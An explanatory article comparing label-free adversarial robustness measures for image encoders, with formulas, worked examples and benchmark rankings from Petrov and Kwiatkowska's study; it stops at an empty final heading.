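# Why label-free robustness measures for encoders disagree, and how to choose among them

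## Encoders, small input changes and robustness without labels

An encoder is a trained neural network that converts an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation or embedding. Other programs then use this list instead of the original input. An encoder is robust if changing the input too slightly for a person to notice barely changes the representation. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) proposes a family of robustness measures that don't need labels, which are records of what each photograph shows. The paper also reports that the encoder with the best result on one measure can have the worst result on another.

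### One encoder, many applications

To build an application on an encoder, a developer adds a head, the component that turns a representation into an answer. The answer may be a class such as "dog", or a depth map giving the distance to each point in the scene. If f is the encoder and g the head, the application computes g(f(x)) for an input x. The simplest head is a linear probe, a single linear layer trained with labels while the encoder's weights stay frozen. Because a probe adds little processing, researchers usually treat its accuracy as a measure of how good the representations are.

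People share encoders mainly because they cost much more to train than heads. Meta trained its DINOv3 encoder on 1.7 billion images, and the largest version has 7 billion parameters, according to the company's announcement, *DINOv3* (2025). Few organisations could repeat that work, but Meta offers the trained encoder for download under a commercial licence. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues designed it to serve many tasks while frozen, as they describe in their paper, also titled *DINOv3* (2025). The World Resources Institute uses it to detect tree loss in satellite images. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical scans with the frozen encoder and a light decoder. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) combines the same family of encoders with a small head that marks manipulated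 regions of a photograph, but its developers also adjust the encoder.

One pass through a frozen encoder can supply several heads, which saves computation but also means that one disturbed representation reaches every head. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) warned more generally that a shared base model creates a single point of failure, and that the models developers adapt from it inherit its defects. Fixes spread less reliably than defects because, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out, nobody can ensure that downstream developers adopt a fix to a model already released.

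Petrov and Kwiatkowska consider an attacker who can download the public encoder and inspect all its weights, but has no access to the private classifier built on it. This attacker can still use the encoder alone to produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on a wider range of applications and degraded performance on classification, segmentation, image retrieval, captioning and question answering without using any of the heads.

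The evidence is less settled on how much protection a developer gains by retraining the encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes such attacks as effective even after fine-tuning on local data. Pulfer and colleagues found that small add-on adapters gave little protection, but that retraining all the weights greatly weakened attacks prepared on the public version. The danger is therefore clearest when the encoder stays frozen or nearly so, which is also the way of using one that takes the least computation.

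### Adversarial perturbations and the budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Such perturbations can defeat a network that tolerates accidental damage. In tests by Pulfer and colleagues, a classifier built on a public encoder coped well with blurring and JPEG compression but failed completely under adversarial attack. They use "robustness" only for resistance to accidental damage and call resistance to attack "security". Petrov and Kwiatkowska, like most researchers in this area, use "robustness" for resistance to attack.

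A test has to limit how much the attacker can change the image, since anyone can change a representation by swapping the whole picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation δ is within budget if it changes no value by more than ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε), though it may change all the pixels at once. A budget of 0.05 allows each colour value to shift by about 13 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

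Finding the most damaging perturbation within the budget exactly is infeasible for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as a benchmark attack. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the loss. PGD moves every value a small fixed step in that direction, projects any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one, and repeats the cycle, often dozens of times. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had earlier introduced a fast attack that takes only one such step.

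PGD returns the worst perturbation it finds, which may not be the worst that exists. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they did not rule out isolated, more damaging points. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images, so it applies to attacks on representations only by analogy. Gradient-based attacks can also fail on networks whose gradients are uninformative, making those networks look more robust than they are.

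### Replacing the label with a distance

In an attack on a classifier, the loss compares the network's output with the correct class, so the attacker needs a label. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace this loss with a distance d between two representations. The distance must never be negative and must be zero only when the representations are identical. Their main experiments use straight-line distance. Pulfer and colleagues instead use the angle between representations, after subtracting the average representation from each. The rest of PGD is unchanged.

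This gives two kinds of attack. Writing x̂ for the perturbed version of x:

- An untargeted attack searches for the x̂ that makes d(f(x̂), f(x)) as large as possible. It drives the representation away from the original, in any direction.
- A targeted attack starts from a second input, x′, and searches for the x̂ that makes d(f(x̂), f(x′)) as small as possible. It might bring the representation of a cat photograph close to that of a particular dog photograph, while the picture still shows a cat.

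Neither formula contains a label, and the target is another image, which can also be unlabeled. The random start matters more here than for a classifier. At the unperturbed image, the untargeted distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there gives no direction in which to move.

Targeted attacks on representations are older than label-free measurement. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that makes the inner layers of a classifier respond to one image as they would to another. The method still used classes, because it picked a target from a different class. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses no classes and instead takes a chosen "threat image" as a fixed reference point in representation space. Its attacks succeeded against encoders from ten training methods.

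### The self-similarity assumption

A change in an input's representation is a fault only if the representation should have stayed the same. Petrov and Kwiatkowska explicitly assume that an imperceptibly changed input should remain closer to its original than to any other input, which they call the self-similarity assumption. They apply it even when the other input is very similar to the original, because the changed version is by definition indistinguishable from the original.

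The assumption, taken literally, cannot hold for every pair of images. If a dataset contains two consecutive video frames that differ by less than ε at every pixel, the second frame is a permitted perturbation of the first, yet its representation can hardly be closer to the first frame's than to its own. Petrov and Kwiatkowska answer that such pairs are rare in a sufficiently diverse dataset, and that there is no clear way to decide which images count as similar without first assuming a task. This answer is reasonable for a broad collection of photographs but would be weaker for footage from a fixed camera, where near-duplicates are normal.

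The assumption also depends on the budget being small enough. Petrov and Kwiatkowska show sample images from attacks with a budget of 0.10. The changes needed to fool ordinary encoders look like noise, but on some encoders trained to resist attack, they begin to resemble features of the target animal. A person can see changes like these, so it is less obvious that an encoder should ignore them.

The assumption includes no threshold for when a displacement is too large. Some encoders produce representations with larger values than others, and within one encoder some regions of the representation space are more crowded, so a raw distance means little by itself. Each label-free measure therefore compares the displacement with distances involving other images, and the measures differ in which distances they use.

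### Why leave labels out

Petrov and Kwiatkowska first object that labels tie an evaluation to one task. Counting how often perturbed photographs are misclassified evaluates the encoder as part of a classifier for those classes. But the same encoder may also be used to estimate depth, or in an application that nobody has built yet. Earlier work on robust encoders nevertheless evaluated them by classification.

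Later evidence suggests this was a real gap. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) examined leading methods for making encoders more robust, whose developers had tested them only on classification. On other tasks, the methods significantly reduced performance both on clean images and under attack, which the classification results alone would not have revealed.

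The other objection is that labels can be incomplete, misleading or stereotyping, and a robustness test that uses them can take on the same biases. For example, a photograph of a dog on a sofa may be labelled only "dog", so a perturbation that hides the sofa doesn't lower the encoder's score. A label-free test can use any suitable collection of images. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used PASS, a dataset with no people or identifying information.

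A label-free measure shows that a representation has moved, but not whether any head's prediction would change. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also trained linear probes on labelled images to check their results.

### The encoders under comparison

A dozen encoders recur in the published comparisons and differ mostly in their training. Several use contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images, known as negatives. Some are ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and others are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches.

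- **ResNet50** is a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs. Its next-to-last layer serves as the representation, and it provides the supervised baseline.
- **PixPro**, from Xie, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Propagate Yourself*, learns to give matching features to the same pixel in two crops of an image, without negatives.
- **AMDIM**, from Bachman, Hjelm and Buchwalter (2019), in *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views*, learns to predict the features of one altered copy of an image from those of another, at several scales.
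- **SimCLR** applies contrastive training in a simple form.
- **SimSiam** matches two altered copies without negatives, and blocks part of the training signal so that all images do not end up with the same representation.
- **MoCo v2** is contrastive and keeps a queue of stored representations to use as negatives.
- **Nonsem** is MoCo with additional negatives that carry little of an image's meaning.
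- **MAE** is a vision transformer that learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the few left visible.
- **MoCo v3** adapts MoCo v2 to a vision transformer.
- **DINO** trains one network to match the output of a second, "teacher" network, without labels.
- **DINOv2** extends DINO with a larger, curated dataset and a task based on hidden patches.
- **CLIP** learns from images paired with their captions.

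These encoders differ in architecture and training length, so a difference in robustness between two of them may have more than one cause. Petrov and Kwiatkowska group AMDIM with the encoders based on ResNet50, but Bachman and colleagues describe a ResNet that they modified substantially for their method. The tested version of SimSiam was trained for 100 passes over its data, MoCo v2 for 200 and PixPro for 400.

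Some encoders also come in adversarially trained versions. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for input perturbations that raise the training loss, then updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) showed that this training can also work without labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used label-free forms of it to fine-tune MoCo v2 and MoCo v3.

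Petrov and Kwiatkowska found that none of the standard self-supervised encoders, those without adversarial training, came first on every robustness measure. An encoder's rank depends on which kind of failure the measure counts. A photo search fails if a perturbed picture's representation moves far enough for unrelated pictures to become its closest matches, whatever those pictures are. For a system that checks identity, the greater risk is that the representation moves close to that of one particular other person. An encoder can resist the first failure and still be vulnerable to the second, or the reverse.

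## How each measure is computed

Petrov and Kwiatkowska define six label-free measures that depend on an attack: three use the untargeted attack and three use the targeted one. In the formulas below, D(a, b) is the distance d(f(a), f(b)) between the representations of images a and b. A clean image is an unperturbed image.

### Measures based on untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack turns x into x̂, and D(x̂, x) is the displacement, the distance its representation has moved. The universal quantile compares the displacement with ordinary distances between images. It is the share of pairs of clean images, x′ and x″, whose representations are no further apart than the displacement:

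universal quantile = P[ D(x′, x″) ≤ D(x̂, x) ]

Lower is better. A value of 5% means the attack moved the representation by about the distance between two unusually similar images. At 100%, the displacement is at least as large as every distance in the sample, so further damage cannot raise the value.

To estimate it, Petrov and Kwiatkowska computed the representations of 10,000 PASS images and the distances between all pairs of them, about 50 million for each encoder. They found this more than enough for a stable distribution. They then attacked 1,000 images and reported the median quantile.

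The universal quantile applies one yardstick to the whole representation space, however crowded each region is. Breakaway risk takes the crowding into account. It is the probability that the perturbed image lies closer to a random other image, x′, than to its own original:

breakaway risk = P[ D(x̂, x′) < D(x̂, x) ]

Breakaway risk is the average share of other images whose representations are closer to the perturbed image's representation than the original image's is. Lower is better here too. Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated it by comparing each of the 1,000 attacked images with every other image in PASS.

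Breakaway risk is computed with the perturbation that moves an image's representation furthest, which is not necessarily the one that brings it closest to other images. It therefore measures the effect of one attack, and another perturbation within the same budget could produce a higher risk.

Small percentages can also be misleading. In a collection of a million images, a breakaway risk of 0.1% means that about 1,000 other images, on average, lie closer to the perturbed image than its original does. A photo search would already have failed long before that point. Nearest-neighbour accuracy captures this stricter requirement:

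nearest-neighbour accuracy = share of attacked images for which no other image x′ has D(x̂, x′) < D(x̂, x)

Higher nearest-neighbour accuracy is better. Petrov and Kwiatkowska added this measure because breakaway risk can become very small for robust encoders. One closer image is enough for a failure, and any more make no difference. Adding images to the collection can therefore lower nearest-neighbour accuracy but never raise it, whereas breakaway risk may change little because it is a share.

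Nearest-neighbour accuracy can vary widely at the same breakaway risk. Suppose 999 of 1,000 attacked images still have their original as the nearest neighbour, while the last one is closer to 10% of a million other images than to its original. Breakaway risk is then 0.01% and nearest-neighbour accuracy is 99.9%. If instead every attacked image is closer to 100 of the million than to its original, breakaway risk is still 0.01%, but nearest-neighbour accuracy is zero.

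To illustrate all three calculations, suppose a collection of five images has the single-number representations 0, 2, 10, 15 and 30. An untargeted attack moves the first image's representation from 0 to 4.

- The displacement is 4. Only one of the ten pairs of clean images is that close together (0 and 2), so the universal quantile is 10%.
- Of the four other images, only the one at 2 is closer to the perturbed image than its original is. The attacked image contributes 25% to breakaway risk.
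- Because one image is closer, the attacked image counts as a failure for nearest-neighbour accuracy.

If the attack moved the image to −4 instead, the universal quantile would still be 10%. But no other image would be closer to the attacked image than the original is, so the contribution to breakaway risk would be zero and the nearest-neighbour test would succeed. The direction of movement affects breakaway risk and the nearest-neighbour test but not the universal quantile.

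### Measures based on targeted attacks

For two images x and y, write x→y for the version of x that a targeted attack has moved towards y, and y→x for the reverse. The relative quantile is the distance still left to the target, divided by the original distance:

relative quantile = D(x→y, y) / D(x, y)

The value is 100% if the attack makes no progress and 0% if the perturbed image has exactly the target's representation, so higher is better. Despite its name, the measure is a ratio, not a quantile of any distribution. It shows how well an encoder prevents one image from impersonating another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reported the median over 1,000 attacked images. They note that a universal quantile could also be computed for targeted attacks, but preferred a measure tied to the particular target.

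The relative quantile involves an attack on only one of the two images. Overlap risk involves both, and is the probability that they pass each other:

overlap risk = P[ D(x, y→x) < D(x, x→y) ]

Both distances start from the clean representation of x. An overlap occurs when the perturbed y is closer to that representation than the perturbed x is. A lower risk is better, because a high risk means that small changes to two different images often cause an overlap, which would make the images hard for a head to distinguish. Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated the risk by attacking 1,000 pairs in both directions and counting the overlaps.

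Such a count treats a narrow overlap and a deep one alike. The adversarial margin keeps the size of the gap:

adversarial margin = [ D(x, y→x) − D(x, x→y) ] / D(x, y)

A higher margin is better, and a negative margin means the pair overlaps. The published figure is the median over pairs, so it is negative when more than half of the pairs overlap.

Suppose again that each representation is a single number, with f(x) = 0 and f(y) = 10. Attacking x towards y moves its representation to 3, and attacking y towards x moves its representation to 6. The perturbed x is still 7 of the original 10 units from f(y), so its relative quantile is 70%. The margin is (6 − 3)/10 = +0.30, and the pair does not overlap.

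If the attacks reach 7 and 4 instead, the relative quantile for x falls to 30%. The margin is (4 − 7)/10 = −0.30, and the pair overlaps. A continuous encoder must then map some permitted version of x and some permitted version of y to the same representation, because each attack passes through every value between its start and end.

An overlap suggests that an encoder may confuse two images, but it doesn't prove that the encoder can give them the same representation. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two images can move past each other without meeting. This can happen even in two dimensions. Suppose x is at (0, 0) and y is at (10, 0), and the attacks move x to (7, 5) and y to (4, −5). The formula counts an overlap because the perturbed x is about 8.6 units from x, while the perturbed y is only about 6.4 units from x. But the two perturbed representations are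 more than 10 units apart.

The two-dimensional case also shows why the relative quantile and the margin are not interchangeable. When both perturbed points lie on the line between x and y, the margin equals the sum of the two relative quantiles minus 1, which is 0.70 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.30 in the first one-dimensional example. With straight-line distance in more dimensions, the margin can never exceed the sum minus 1, but it can be much lower because the attack may also move an image off that line. In the two-dimensional case, the relative quantiles are about 58% and 64%, which would give a margin of +0.22 on a line, but the actual margin is −0.22.

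### What rescaling leaves unchanged

All six measures can compare encoders whose outputs differ in scale. Multiplying every representation by 100 makes all straight-line distances 100 times larger. In the universal quantile, breakaway risk, nearest-neighbour accuracy and overlap risk, both sides of the comparison grow by the same factor, so the outcome doesn't change. In the relative quantile and the adversarial margin, the factor cancels out of the fraction.

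The attack doesn't change either, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each step, and multiplying a distance by a positive number doesn't change that sign. The attack therefore finds the same perturbed images, and all six scores stay the same. This holds only if every coordinate is multiplied by the same factor. Stretching some coordinates more than others can change which images are close together.

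Squaring every distance would not change the four measures based on comparisons, because it preserves the order from nearest to furthest, but it would change the two ratios. In the first one-dimensional example, the relative quantile would fall from 70% to 49%, and the margin from 0.30 to 0.27. Relative quantiles from two publications are therefore comparable only if both use the same distance.

### Center smoothing

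PGD can miss the worst perturbation. A certificate gives an upper bound on the effect of any perturbation of a given size.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) developed such a certificate for networks that output something other than a class. The method replaces the encoder f with a smoothed version, f̄. To compute f̄(x) for an image x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of x and encodes them all. It then looks for the smallest ball in representation space that holds at least half of the results, and uses the ball's centre as f̄(x). A few extreme results cannot move this centre far, though they could move an average.

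For a chosen size of input change, ε₁, the method computes a bound ε₂ such that, with high probability,

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ ε₂ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε₁

A smaller ε₂ is better. The size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The proof rests on the fact that a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. If a ball holds a share p of the noisy representations of x, it must hold at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε₁/σ) of those of x′, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The argument then runs as follows:

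1. Choose a ball around f̄(x) with a radius R large enough to hold more than half of the noisy representations of any permitted x′.
2. The smallest ball that defines f̄(x′) holds at least half of those same representations. Together the two balls hold more than 100%, so they must share at least one point.
3. The ball for x′ cannot have a radius larger than R, because the ball around f̄(x) already holds more than half of the points and the ball for x′ is the smallest that holds half.
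4. Going from one centre to the shared point and on to the other centre covers at most 2R, so f̄(x) and f̄(x′) are no more than 2R apart.

The required ball grows quickly with the size of the change. With Kumar and Goldstein's allowance for sampling error, it must hold about 87% of the noisy representations of x when ε₁ equals σ, and about 98% when ε₁ is twice σ.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is impractical for many distances. Kumar and Goldstein instead centre the ball on the sampled representation with the smallest median distance to the others, which loosens the bound from 2R to 3R. In most of their experiments they used 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and a million to estimate R, for an overall confidence of 99%. If the samples do not yield a reliable centre, the method returns no result.

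Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied the method to 200 images, with σ = 0.25 and up to 100,000 noisy copies of each. They give the source of the images as PASS in their chart captions and as the ImageNet test set in their appendix, but the calculation uses no labels in either case. Because the certified radius depends on the scale of the representations, they converted it to a universal quantile before comparing encoders. They describe the certificate as a bound on the radius that contains at least half of the noisy representations. Kumar and Goldstein's theorem is stronger because it limits how far the smoothed representation can move when the image changes.

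The guarantee covers only the smoothed encoder, so an application that runs the original encoder once on each image gets no protection from it. It also covers a different set of changes from the PGD attacks. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by 0.05 produces a change of length 19. A certificate for ε₁ = 0.5, twice the noise level that Petrov and Kwiatkowska used, covers an evenly spread change of only about 0.0013 per value. But it also covers a change of 0.5 to a single value, which the per-pixel budget of 0.05 forbids. A good center-smoothing result therefore does not show that the encoder would also do well under PGD.

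The choice of distance also affects the certificate. Kumar and Goldstein show in their supplement that the angle between two representations needs no modification. Cosine distance satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, so the bound rises from 3R to as much as 10R. They also found that certificates were looser when they trained the network without noise. A weak certificate may therefore partly reflect how the encoder was trained to handle noise, not only how it responds to deliberate attack.

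### The verified radius in RVCL

The RVCL framework, from Wang and Liu's *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning* (2022), certifies a comparison between an image x and a different image x⁻, called the negative. The encoder passes at budget ε if every version of x within that budget remains more similar to x than to x⁻, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations. The robust radius for that pair is the largest budget at which the encoder passes, and a larger radius is better.

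This turns the self-similarity assumption into a provable statement about one pair of images. Breakaway risk counts how many comparisons fail after one attack with a fixed budget, while RVCL searches for the budget at which failure first becomes possible for a given comparison.

The calculation relies on a simple rearrangement. Let u(a) be the representation of image a, scaled to length 1. A perturbed image x′ is more similar to x than to x⁻ exactly when

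[ u(x) − u(x⁻) ] · f(x′) > 0

The length of f(x′) affects both similarities equally, so it drops out. The expression in square brackets is fixed once the pair is chosen, so the whole formula is equivalent to adding one linear layer to the encoder. Existing verification programs for classifiers can then calculate a lower bound on the formula over all permitted perturbations. If that bound is positive, no perturbation within the budget can make x′ more similar to the negative.

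Wang and Liu repeat this test with larger and smaller budgets until they find the largest one the program can verify. That budget is the certified radius, which can never exceed the true robust radius. They average the certified radius over images and negatives, typically 100 images with 10 negatives each.

Unlike center smoothing's guarantee, this one involves no sampling error and applies to the original encoder. It also uses the same per-pixel budget as the PGD attacks. But it covers only the chosen negatives, so a perturbed image could still end up closer to an image outside that set.

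The larger obstacle is computation. Wang and Liu tested encoders with two to four convolutional layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are at most 32 pixels wide. A ResNet50 has about 50 layers and usually processes much larger images. Even on small networks, the result depends heavily on the verification program. For one MNIST encoder, an attack failed on all 100 test pairs. The stronger of two programs proved 85 of those pairs safe, while the faster one proved only 3. A low certified radius may therefore come from a loose calculation rather than a fragile encoder. The faster program needed about one second for an MNIST image with five negatives, while the stronger one needed nearly eight minutes.

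Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe RVCL as focused on contrastive models, whereas their own measures work with any encoder. But the inequality above does not depend on contrastive training, so network size seems to restrict RVCL's use more than the training method does. In a longer version of *RVCL*, Wang and Liu (2023) added a probabilistic form of the verification problem.

### The average certified radius needs labels

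The tables in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's paper list an "average certified radius" directly below the label-free measures, but this score evaluates a classifier. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, used certified radii to train and assess classifiers. For each image, the certified radius is a length of input change within which a smoothed classifier is guaranteed to keep the correct class:

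certified radius = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here p₁ is the probability that the classifier assigns the correct class to a noisy copy of the image, and p₂ is the probability of the most likely wrong class. If the smoothed classifier misclassifies the image, the radius is zero.

To get such a classifier, Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a linear probe on each encoder, using ImageNet labels and images with added noise. They then tested it on 200 labelled images and, by their description, averaged the radius over those it classified correctly. Both training the probe and computing the score therefore use labels. Higher is better, but a high score may mean that the encoder separates ImageNet classes well, that its representations are stable, or both. The score is a length in input space, although the tables print it with a percent sign.

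The name can cause further confusion because Wang and Liu use it for both RVCL's label-free average over pairs of images and the average for a classifier with labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's figure is of the second kind.

### The measures side by side

How a measure combines its individual results affects how to read it. For example, the median relative quantile can be 70% even when one attack in ten reaches its target exactly. A few extreme images can make a mean high or low, and a count ignores how severe each failure was. In the table, "count" means the share of tested cases that failed or succeeded.

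| Measure | Attack or method | What it compares | Better | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile | Untargeted attack | Displacement of an image, against distances between clean images | Lower | Median over images |
| Breakaway risk | Untargeted attack | Distance to the original, against distance to a random other image | Lower | Count of comparisons |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Untargeted attack | Distance to the original, against distance to the closest other image | Higher | Count of images |
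| Relative quantile | Targeted attack | Distance left to the target, against the original distance | Higher | Median over images |
| Overlap risk | Targeted attacks in both directions | Distances of the two perturbed images from one clean image | Lower | Count of pairs |
| Adversarial margin | Targeted attacks in both directions | Gap between those two distances, against the original distance | Higher | Median over pairs |
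| Center smoothing | Random noise, no attack | Smoothed representations before and after any change of limited length | Lower | One bound per image, shown as a median or a distribution |
| RVCL certified radius | Verification program, no attack | Similarity to the original, against similarity to a chosen negative | Higher | Mean over pairs |
| Average certified radius (needs labels) | Random noise and a linear probe, no attack | Probability of the correct class, against that of the likeliest wrong class | Higher | Mean over images |

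## How the same encoders rank under different measures

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied all six attack-based measures to the same encoders, so their tables show how much the measures agree in practice. The results date from 2022 and cover older encoders, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for choosing an encoder today.

### The 2022 benchmark

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested seven encoders that they classed as ResNet50-based: the supervised ResNet50 and six self-supervised encoders (PixPro, AMDIM, SimCLR, SimSiam, Nonsem and MoCo v2). They attacked every encoder on the same 1,000 images from PASS, changing each pixel value by 0.001 per step.

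Petrov and Kwiatkowska used attacks of different lengths for different measures. For the two quantiles, they reported results at several lengths between 5 and 50 steps, with budgets of 0.05 and 0.10. They used 25 steps for breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy, and 10 for overlap risk and the adversarial margin, all with a budget of 0.05. These settings may explain some of the disagreement between measures. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of 42 frozen encoders can change when an attack gets more steps.

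The table below gives each encoder's scores at a budget of 0.05, with ranks in brackets (1 is the most robust). The universal quantile is from the 5-step attack because all seven encoders score 99.9% after 50 steps and can't be ranked. The relative quantile is from the 50-step attack, the longest in the benchmark.

| Encoder | Universal quantile (lower is better) | Relative quantile (higher is better) | Breakaway risk (lower is better) | Overlap risk (lower is better) | Median adversarial margin (higher is better) |
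|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.70% (7) | 27.42% (5) | 0.120% (2) | 92.48% (6) | −18.57% (6) |
| PixPro | 14.35% (1) | 37.57% (2) | 0.190% (4) | 39.65% (2) | 4.08% (1) |
| AMDIM | 81.30% (6) | 44.28% (1) | 0.414% (7) | 34.30% (1) | 2.72% (2) |
| SimCLR | 43.65% (2) | 36.38% (3) | 0.039% (1) | 45.61% (4) | 1.23% (4) |
| SimSiam | 72.55% (5) | 28.13% (4) | 0.146% (3) | 40.72% (3) | 1.60% (3) |
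| Nonsem | 46.80% (3) | 22.23% (6) | 0.211% (5) | 93.46% (7) | −27.18% (7) |
| MoCo v2 | 65.10% (4) | 20.51% (7) | 0.254% (6) | 91.80% (5) | −16.50% (5) |

AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk and the highest breakaway risk. On average, about 4,140 of every million other images lie closer to an attacked AMDIM representation than the original image does, compared with 390 for SimCLR. ResNet50 shows the opposite pattern. It has the second-lowest breakaway risk, but 92% of its attacked pairs overlap.

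PixPro ranks first on the universal quantile by a wide margin. Its typical displacement after five steps is no larger than the distance between two fairly similar images, whereas ResNet50's exceeds almost every distance between clean images. On breakaway risk, however, ResNet50 ranks second and PixPro fourth.

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is missing from the table because it hardly separates these encoders. AMDIM and SimCLR score 0.1%, which is one image in 1,000, and the other five score zero.

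Some neighbouring encoders score too closely to rank reliably. With 1,000 pairs, random sampling alone can shift an overlap risk near 40% by about three percentage points either way, so PixPro and SimSiam are effectively tied. MoCo v2, ResNet50 and Nonsem are also effectively tied, with risks between 91% and 94%. Overlap risk mainly separates the four encoders between 34% and 46% from the three above 90%. AMDIM leads PixPro by about five points, so it is less certain to be first than to belong in the lower-risk group. Its last place on breakaway risk looks firmer, because the next-worst encoder, MoCo v2, scores 0.254%.

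### How far the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For n encoders without ties, with d the difference between an encoder's two ranks, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For breakaway risk and overlap risk, the differences, from the top of the table to the bottom, are −4, 2, 6, −3, 0, −2 and 1. Their squares add up to 70, so the correlation is 1 − 420/336 = −0.25. The paper itself contains no such correlations. Those below are new calculations from its published scores:

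| | Relative quantile | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Adversarial margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal quantile** | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| **Relative quantile** | | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| **Breakaway risk** | | | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| **Overlap risk** | | | | 0.96 |

The three measures based on targeted attacks rank the encoders similarly. The universal quantile and breakaway risk, both based on untargeted attacks, rank them differently from those three and from each other.

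The highest correlation, 0.96, almost follows from the definitions, because overlap risk is the share of the same attacked pairs whose margin is negative. Reporting both measures so doesn't provide two independent pieces of evidence about which encoder is more robust. The relative quantile has no such fixed link to overlap risk, but both depend on how far an attack can move one image towards another, so their correlation of 0.86 is unsurprising.

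With only seven encoders, a correlation must reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that two unrelated measures would produce one that strong by chance about one time in twenty. Only the three correlations among the targeted measures reach this threshold.

The low correlations don't prove that the measures are unrelated. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.84 to 0.62 for the correlation of −0.25, which includes both strong disagreement and fairly good agreement. The calculation also treats the encoders as a random sample, although they are a handful of well-known public models. The ranks contradict each other whether or not the sample is random, and anyone choosing among these seven encoders would have to deal with that.

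AMDIM, the encoder whose architecture differs most from a standard ResNet50, has a large influence on these results. It contributes 36 of the 70 points in the sum of squared rank differences between breakaway and overlap risk. Removing it raises the correlation between those two measures from −0.25 to 0.20, and the correlation between breakaway risk and the relative quantile from 0.00 to 0.60. The evidence for outright opposition between the measures therefore comes largely from this one encoder, though most of the agreement outside the targeted group remains weak even without it.

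The average certified radius, the score that needs labels, ranks the encoders differently again. AMDIM comes first and SimCLR sixth, almost the reverse of their places on breakaway risk. Across the seven encoders, the correlation between the two measures is −0.75, just short of statistical significance.

### Two vision transformers

In their appendix, Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested two vision transformers, MAE and MoCo v3. With the same settings as in the first table, MAE has the best universal quantile (3.2%), overlap risk (19.8%) and adversarial margin (11.1%) of the nine encoders without adversarial training. It ranks fourth on the relative quantile (33.7%) and seventh on breakaway risk (0.238%). MAE's overlap risk is less than half of SimCLR's, but its breakaway risk is six times as high.

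MoCo v3 does poorly on most measures. Its universal quantile is 91.1%, and its relative quantile of 20.3% is the lowest of the nine encoders. It ranks sixth on breakaway risk (0.230%), overlap risk (62.8%) and margin (−3.4%).

Adding these two encoders does not change the main pattern. Breakaway risk now has a correlation of −0.30 with overlap risk and 0.00 with the universal quantile. Overlap risk and the relative quantile still agree, with a correlation of 0.72. The universal quantile now agrees somewhat better with overlap risk, at 0.43, mostly because MAE ranks first on both.

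Petrov and Kwiatkowska infer from comparing MAE with MoCo v3 that the training objective, not the architecture, determines robustness. But their MAE was a large transformer and their MoCo v3 a small one, so size could also explain the gap. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found that MoCo v3 was less robust as a vision transformer than as a ResNet, while DINO was more robust as a transformer. Architecture and training objective therefore seem to interact, so a rank applies to a specific trained model rather than to its training method in general.

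### When nearly all the measures improve together

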